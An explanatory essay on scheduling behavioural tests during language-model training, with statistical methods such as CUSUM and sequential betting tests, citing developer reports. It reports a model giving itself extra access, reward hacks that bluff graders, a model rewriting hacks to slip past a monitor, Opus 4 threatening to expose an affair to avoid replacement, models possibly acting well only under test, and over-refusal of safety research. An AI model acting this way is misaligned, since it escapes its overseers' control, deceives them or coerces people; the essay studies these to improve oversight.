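Some failures appeared only when employees began using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

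Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the most concerning behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview's early pilot similarly appeared during complex internal use rather than in the company's tests. For example, the model sometimes got around an obstacle by giving itself more access. Anthropic admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the model internally.

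It then added several reinforcement-learning environments to the training that penalized the model for taking more access than it should, making destructive changes or exceeding its task. In some, the bad action had already happened, and the model earned reward for admitting it and not making things worse. Internal use therefore served as a test partway through training, even though most policies would class it as deployment.

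Adding these environments was also an unscheduled transition, because it changed the mix of rewards in response to the model's behavior. Anyone who later noticed a jump in the model's honesty about its mistakes would need to know when developers added the environments, and a schedule written before the run would not include that date.

### OpenAI's limits on reinforcement learning

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed some training until it had more evidence about its models' behaviour. It had early signs that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if there are no plans to release it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had also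 shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold.

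So a capability forecast had led OpenAI to test just before a major planned transition. But small runs may not show what a large one will do. The drift towards the grader in o3 did not appear in OLMo 3's much shorter reinforcement learning, so finding no problem in a short run would be weak evidence that a longer one is safe.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still developing a framework for this.

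OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, groups its safeguards under research, internal deployment and external deployment. The research heading refers to containment in isolated environments, and alignment tests first appear in the internal deployment heading. These groups reflect who has access to a model more than how the company is training it.

OpenAI also monitors reinforcement learning continuously. The company said in August that classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

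Continuous monitoring can catch a sudden change between planned tests, but only in situations that arise during training. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning had no safety prompts, so a monitor would have recorded few harmful requests and could have missed a large fall in refusal. To detect that fall, someone would have had to test the model on harmful requests in addition to the mathematics and coding problems used in training.

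### Checking the training data

A developer can also look for the cause of a bad behaviour before the model learns it. According to its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed reinforcement-learning environments before training to find mismatches between prompts and their rewards, as well as reward hacks, which are ways to earn reward without properly doing the task. This review caught many faults but missed some until the model had trained on them. In a separate review, Anthropic checked whether gaining power or resources would help a model earn more reward, and found nothing concerning.

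Anthropic monitors the model's attempts at tasks during training and uses the same tools to filter SFT data. It tested a key part of this system on known reward hacks and classified about 90% of them as detectable, meaning the monitor would have flagged them often enough to raise a severe issue. The monitor did not reliably catch the others, including one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. This hack is directly relevant to honesty because rewarding it would teach a model to bluff.

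Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to disguise the detectable hacks. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the severe threshold. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model succeeded with about 40% of the hacks. Anthropic doesn't train models against the monitor, so it considers the second test unrealistically hard.

Such reviews can miss technical errors. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, the code that calculated rewards mistakenly had access to the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic, like OpenAI, normally avoids. The error affected computer-use tasks, office tasks and a few scientific environments, and it had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It in effect changed part of the training objective unintentionally, and Anthropic doesn't know whether it changed how the final model reasons.

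Some problems don't show up in individual training examples. Anthropic cites refusals, because a model needs a good balance of examples in which it refuses and examples in which it helps. A dataset can teach too much or too little refusal even when every example in it looks harmless. OLMo 3's preference pairs raised sycophancy in much the same way. Reviewing training data can therefore reduce the need for behavioural tests but can't replace them.

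### Training until the tests pass

If a developer runs the same tests on successive snapshots and keeps adjusting the training until one passes, the released model is certain to pass those tests. Its passing is therefore much weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Critics raised this objection to the Opus 4 assessment soon after Anthropic published it.

Part of the problem is that a flawed model can pass a test by luck. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests, it has about an 8% chance of passing a 50-question test without a failure. If the developer tests 20 equally flawed snapshots and their results are independent, at least one will pass about 80% of the time. That snapshot would still have only an 8% chance of passing a fresh set of 50 questions. Real snapshots from one run tend to fail on the same questions, so the chance that at least one passes is lower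 than 80%.

Training can also correct a model's behavior in the tested cases without changing its general tendency to misbehave. For instance, if a model misbehaves in a fictional company's email system, a developer could train it on similar emails until it behaves well there, but it might still misbehave when it has access to a bank account. A third possibility, and the hardest to rule out, is that the model recognizes tests and behaves well only during them, which more rounds of the same tests would not reveal.

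Researchers who worked on the assessment replied that they had mostly searched for new ways to make the model misbehave and relied less on fixed sets of questions. They also had not tried to fix everything they found. In one test, Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The researchers did not understand why, and thought that training it on similar situations would be too narrow a fix, so they did not target the behaviour directly.

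They accepted part of the objection. A developer can also train until its best searches stop finding problems, which raises the same difficulty later, and they had not kept testing strictly separate from training. But they argued that testing early snapshots provides some protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model would probably have slipped up earlier in its development, when it was less able to hide them. They also stressed that the assessment was not a safety case. They thought the release was safe mainly because Opus 4 lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe.

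In its 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls this kind of overfitting "Goodharting". To limit it, the company keeps its monitoring and broad audits separate from training. When either reveals a problem, staff build a simple test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix come from a third source.

Anthropic noticed that a model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. It traced the refusals to an imbalance between two existing datasets, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Correcting the imbalance reduced the refusals without any training on AI safety requests. This is better evidence that the fix generalizes than success on the kind of prompt used in training would be.

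Even so, audits and training are not fully separate. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits influence training indirectly, because it acts on their findings. If it then uses the same audits to assess the next snapshot, they become slightly less independent with each round. The company considered the resulting risk low for Mythos Preview. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi argues that repeated testing and repair can work if it leads a developer to the underlying problem, but that patching one symptom after another leaves a "time bomb".

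The objection is a particular problem for anyone trying to work out when a behaviour changed, because repeating the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces noise but makes overfitting more likely. A developer could resolve this by keeping two sets of prompts. The training team would use one set to find and fix problems. Another team would run the second set at every checkpoint and withhold the results from anyone choosing the training data, unless the results were serious enough to stop the run.

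## How should testing effort be divided between transitions and the rest of training?

A developer with a fixed budget should test a model just before and just after every transition, then spread most of the remaining tests evenly over the rest of training. A transition is probably riskier than any other short stretch of a run. But a run has only a few transitions, so most shifts in behavior may still happen between them.

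### What a test during training is for

A final test before release can catch a lasting loss of refusal no matter when it began. An earlier test narrows down when the loss happened, which helps the developer find the cause. It also shortens the repair, because the developer can go back to a recent checkpoint instead of repeating weeks of training. And it protects employees and outside testers who use the model before release.

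A temporary dip matters only if someone uses the model or starts another run from it while the dip lasts. A developer should therefore test any checkpoint before giving it to staff or starting another run from it, wherever it falls in the schedule.

Testing intermediate checkpoints can't replace testing the finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that if a capability can appear after a little more training, tests of earlier checkpoints give limited assurance about the finished model. The same is true if a little more training can make a model stop refusing requests it used to refuse.

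### An example with 40 tests

As a hypothetical example, suppose a training run has five transitions, and the rest of the run is divided into 200 equal intervals. Each transition has a 20% chance of causing a lasting shift in refusal, and each interval has a 1% chance. On average, the transitions would cause one shift and the intervals would cause two. Transitions would therefore account for only a third of the shifts, even though each transition is 20 times as likely to cause one as an ordinary interval.

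Let h be the chance of a shift per interval in some part of the run, and n the number of tests per interval there. With evenly spaced tests, a shift goes unnoticed for half a gap on average, or 1/(2n) intervals. If a test costs c₁ and each interval with an unnoticed shift costs c₂, the expected cost per interval is

$$c_1 n+\frac{c_2h}{2n},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad n=\sqrt{\frac{c_2h}{2c_1}}$$

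*Inspection Policies*, a reliability-engineering chapter on equipment such as standby generators and stored missiles, calls this Keller's method. Because of the square root, 20 times the risk justifies only about 4.5 times as many tests. Each extra test in the same place shortens the delay less than the one before.

With 40 tests before the final one, the rule gives about 0.8 of a test to each transition and one test to every five or six ordinary intervals. In practice, the developer could run one test immediately before and one immediately after each of the five transitions, and use the other 30 to divide the rest of training into gaps of about 5.6 intervals. The test just before each transition also serves as the last test of the preceding stretch of ordinary training.

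The table compares this plan with two others. Delays are in intervals, and the total counts one transition shift and two ordinary ones.

| Plan | Average delay, shift at a transition | Average delay, shift elsewhere | Total expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs at transitions, the rest spaced evenly | 0.5 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| All 40 tests spaced evenly | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Pairs at transitions and nothing else | 0.5 | 16.7 | 33.8 |

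Knowing where the transitions are reduces the total delay by only about a fifth compared with spacing the tests evenly. Ignoring the rest of training adds far more delay than this saves, and moving all 40 tests to the transitions would barely help, because the two ordinary shifts would still go unnoticed for a long time.

Paired tests are better than evenly spaced tests for finding what caused a shift. Suppose the interval containing the transition has a 20% risk of a shift in refusal, made up of 19 percentage points from the transition and the 1% background risk present in every interval. If refusal shifts between the paired tests, there is a 95% chance that the transition caused it. With even spacing, the gap between tests also includes four ordinary intervals, and the chance falls to about 79%.

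### Changing the assumptions

The best split depends on the rates, which nobody has measured for refusal.

| Chance of a shift per transition | Chance per ordinary interval | Share of shifts at transitions | Share of tests at transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 11% | 5% |
| 20% | 1% | 33% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 83% | 26% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 98% | 53% |

Even when 98% of shifts happen at transitions, the rule puts almost half of the tests elsewhere.

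A developer who can't estimate the rates could plan for the worst case instead. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes such a solution for an unknown probability of failure. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives a simple rule for the related problem of tracing a bad outcome back to one of many steps. If all steps obscure the cause equally, the longest distance from any step to the next inspection determines the difficulty, so even spacing is best. If some steps obscure the cause more, inspections should be closer together around them. A transition that changes the data, learning rate and batch size at once is plausibly such a step.

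The harm from noticing a shift late affects how many tests to run more than where to place them. If an unnoticed shift is four times as harmful throughout the run, the developer should run twice as many tests everywhere. If it is more harmful only after employees start using the model, the extra tests belong in that period. In the example, 40 tests is about right if the developer would run up to about 6.5 extra tests to avoid one interval with an unnoticed shift.

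Detecting smaller shifts takes more prompts. In its simplest form, Miller's formula for the number of independent prompts needed is

$$N=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest shift the developer wants to detect, and v is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two checkpoints' scores. The z values are 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For a model that refuses 90% of requests, with a correlation of 0.8 between checkpoints, v is 0.036. Detecting a 5-point shift then takes about 113 prompts, and detecting a 2-point shift takes about 706. About 4,500 prompts are therefore enough for 40 tests for a 5-point shift, or six for a 2-point shift. In one of Miller's examples, sampling ten answers per prompt instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

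A result of "no change" also needs a margin of error. With 113 prompts, it is compatible with a fall of up to about 3.5 points, so a model could lose 3 points at each of five transitions without any single test showing a clear fall. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change a test could have missed. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed early reference, as well as with the previous checkpoint, would help reveal small losses that add up.

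### False alarms over a whole run

At a 5% false-alarm rate, 40 tests would produce two false alarms on average, as many as the real shifts expected between transitions. Statisticians study this problem as change-point detection, which looks for when a series of measurements starts to behave differently.

A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let yᵢ be how far the refusal rate in test i falls below its normal level, in standard errors. The developer keeps a running total

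$$C_i=\max(0,\;C_{i-1}+y_i-k)$$

and investigates when it exceeds a threshold H. A second total watches for increases. With k = 0.5 and H = 5, a steady fall of one standard error adds about 0.5 per test and triggers an alarm after about ten. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares this with a rule that raises an alarm only if a single result is more than three standard errors from normal. The figures are the average number of tests before an alarm.

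| True shift, in standard errors | Single-result rule | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

With 500 prompts and a 90% refusal rate, one standard error is about 1.3 points. The single-result rule would need an average of 44 tests to detect a lasting fall of that size, more than the 40 tests in the plan. For a fall of 4 points, the two methods are about equally fast.

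The head start comes from factories, where engineers want a more sensitive chart just after restarting a process, in case a repair didn't work. They start the total at H/2 instead of zero. A developer could do the same at each transition, but five head starts would cause more false alarms than the table shows, because its figures are for only one.

These charts need a stable normal level, so they suit long stages in which refusal should stay about the same, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics. They are less suited to SFT, which is supposed to raise refusal. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes change-point monitoring of refusal and other behaviours in deployed models. Xie notes that a detected change may invalidate earlier calibration, in which case the operator has to redo it. During training, a developer could use the old normal level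 to judge whether a transition changed anything, then estimate a new one for the next stage.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) has already used CUSUM on training checkpoints to find when a model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones changed. The checkpoints were further apart later in training, so it dated later changes less precisely.

The average time between false alarms can make a method seem safer than it is. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) equates an average of 100 steps with a 1% false-alarm rate per step. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 tests is 33%. CUSUM averages 465 steps between false alarms, which lowers the chance to about 8%, but a developer who used it to track ten unrelated behaviours would still have a nearly 60% chance of at least one false alarm.

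The average number of tests before a false alarm can also be high even when early false alarms are common, and *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) argues that controlling this average is not enough. For example, a method that raised a false alarm on the first test half of the time, and otherwise after 1,000 tests, would have an average of about 500. For a training run, the chance of any false alarm within a stage is more useful. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) defines a similar error rate over a moving window and uses simulations to set the alarm threshold, because successive tests are highly dependent.

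### Stopping a test early

Large shifts take few prompts to detect, so a developer can save effort by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong. But checking an ordinary significance test after every batch and stopping at the first significant result increases false alarms. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by treating the evidence as winnings from a series of bets.

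The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two models' scores on the same prompts will differ. It raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20. If the models behave identically, the bets are fair and wealth doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks.

A simplified version multiplies wealth by 1.5 when only the new checkpoint gives harmful help, multiplies it by 0.5 when only the old one does, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the new checkpoint alone gives harmful help on 12% of prompts and the old one alone on 4%, wealth would typically reach 20 after about 145 prompts. In the real test, a small neural network learns how to bet from earlier answers.

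Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models and saved ten checkpoints of each. Using up to 2,000 prompts, they detected even the least changed Llama 3 8B checkpoints almost 80% of the time. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. However, they measured how toxic the answers were, not whether the models refused.

The test also has a tolerance, so that it ignores small differences. In one experiment, the tolerance was the difference that new sampling settings alone would cause. During training, a reasonable tolerance might be the usual difference between neighbouring checkpoints from the same stage.

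The 5% limit on false alarms applies to one pair of models. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 40 comparisons, the developer could raise the wealth threshold from 20 to 800. In the simplified version, detection would then take about 320 prompts. Richter and colleagues suggest using their test as a lightweight screen before a full evaluation. The test isn't designed to find very narrow changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only after a rare trigger phrase.

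### Pairs, control runs and cheap probes

A test on each side of a transition takes little compute but can't rule out coincidence, which a control run on the old settings can do. In the example, continuing the old settings for one interval after each of the five transitions would add about 2.4% to the training. The developer could avoid most of this extra training by storing the full training state at each transition and running the control only after an alarm. The example would then need about one control run on average instead of five, plus any that false alarms prompted.

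Averaging results over several checkpoints from each run makes a control more informative. In Wang's five-checkpoint example, this raised the difference between two runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

A short control run would still miss effects that don't appear until the next training stage, such as the difference between Lu and colleagues' branches. To find them, the developer has to train both copies through that stage, or at least through a small trial of it.

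Probes that take less effort than a full suite of tests allow more frequent testing. Suppose each probe takes a tenth as much. With the effort needed for 40 suites, a developer could probe all 200 ordinary intervals and still run 20 suites. The developer could run ten of these around the transitions and one in the middle of each of the six stretches of ordinary training, leaving four to follow up alarms from the probes. A shift the probes caught would go unnoticed for about half an interval, and one they missed for about eight. This plan beats the original one only if the probes catch more than about 71% of ordinary shifts.

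That may be hard to achieve with a single score. In a preliminary test covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two while the overall score stayed the same. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* proposes its simple tests as monitors that take little compute, but results on one dataset were often a poor guide to results on another. Developers would do better with separate probes for refusal, honesty and reasoning.

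Developers can also probe a model's internal activations, which sometimes change before its answers do. In Kaplan's experiment, a reasoning model's activations shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice in its fine-tuning data grew, but when it reasoned before answering, its answers showed no clear effect until that share reached 90%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that internal and behavioural changes need not happen at the same time, so a change in activations is better treated as a reason to run a full test suite than as proof that behaviour has shifted.

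After an alarm, the developer can test saved checkpoints to find when the behaviour changed. If a lasting shift happened somewhere in a gap of six intervals, repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint of the remaining range finds the right interval in about three tests. A gap of 33 intervals takes five or six. Saving checkpoints often takes few resources and lets the developer run these tests only if they become necessary. The search can fail if the behaviour swings back and forth, as some behaviours did during OLMo 3's pretraining, because the middle checkpoint may look normal by chance.

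### The bias from looking only at transitions

Transitions are practical points to test because developers know when they will happen, can prepare the tests and a control run, and have a specific change to undo if something goes wrong. A shift in behavior in the middle of a stage is harder to trace, since the only possible causes may be ordinary batches of shuffled data.

But a developer who tests only at transitions will find shifts only there. Suppose the developer in the example runs one test after each transition and a final test at the end. Of the three expected shifts, about 2.7 would first appear in a test just after a transition, because most shifts in ordinary training would go unnoticed until then. The developer might blame transitions for all of them, although transitions caused only about one. Testing both before and after each transition would let the developer separate the shifts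 caused by transitions from those in ordinary training, but only by also comparing the test after each transition with the one before the next.

The mistake can then affect later runs. If the developer concludes that shifts happen only at transitions, the square-root rule will assign no tests to the rest of training, so no new evidence can correct the estimate.

If spaced tests cover all 200 ordinary intervals and find no lasting shift, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.5% per interval. If the developer tests at each end of only 30 ordinary intervals and finds none, the results show only that the rate is below about 10%. Temporary shifts are harder to rule out because they can begin and end between two tests.

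Some of the spaced tests should come at unpredictable times. *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (Viscolani, 1992) gives the example of a taxpayer who knows the date of a tax inspection and could start paying just before it. A training team that knows which checkpoints will be tested may adjust the training until those checkpoints pass. Critics raised this problem about Anthropic's snapshots.

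Testing at completely random times doubles the average delay between a change and the next test, from half the average gap between tests to the full gap. A developer can avoid most of this increase by dividing the stage into equal blocks and testing at one random time in each, which makes the average delay only about a sixth longer than with regular tests.
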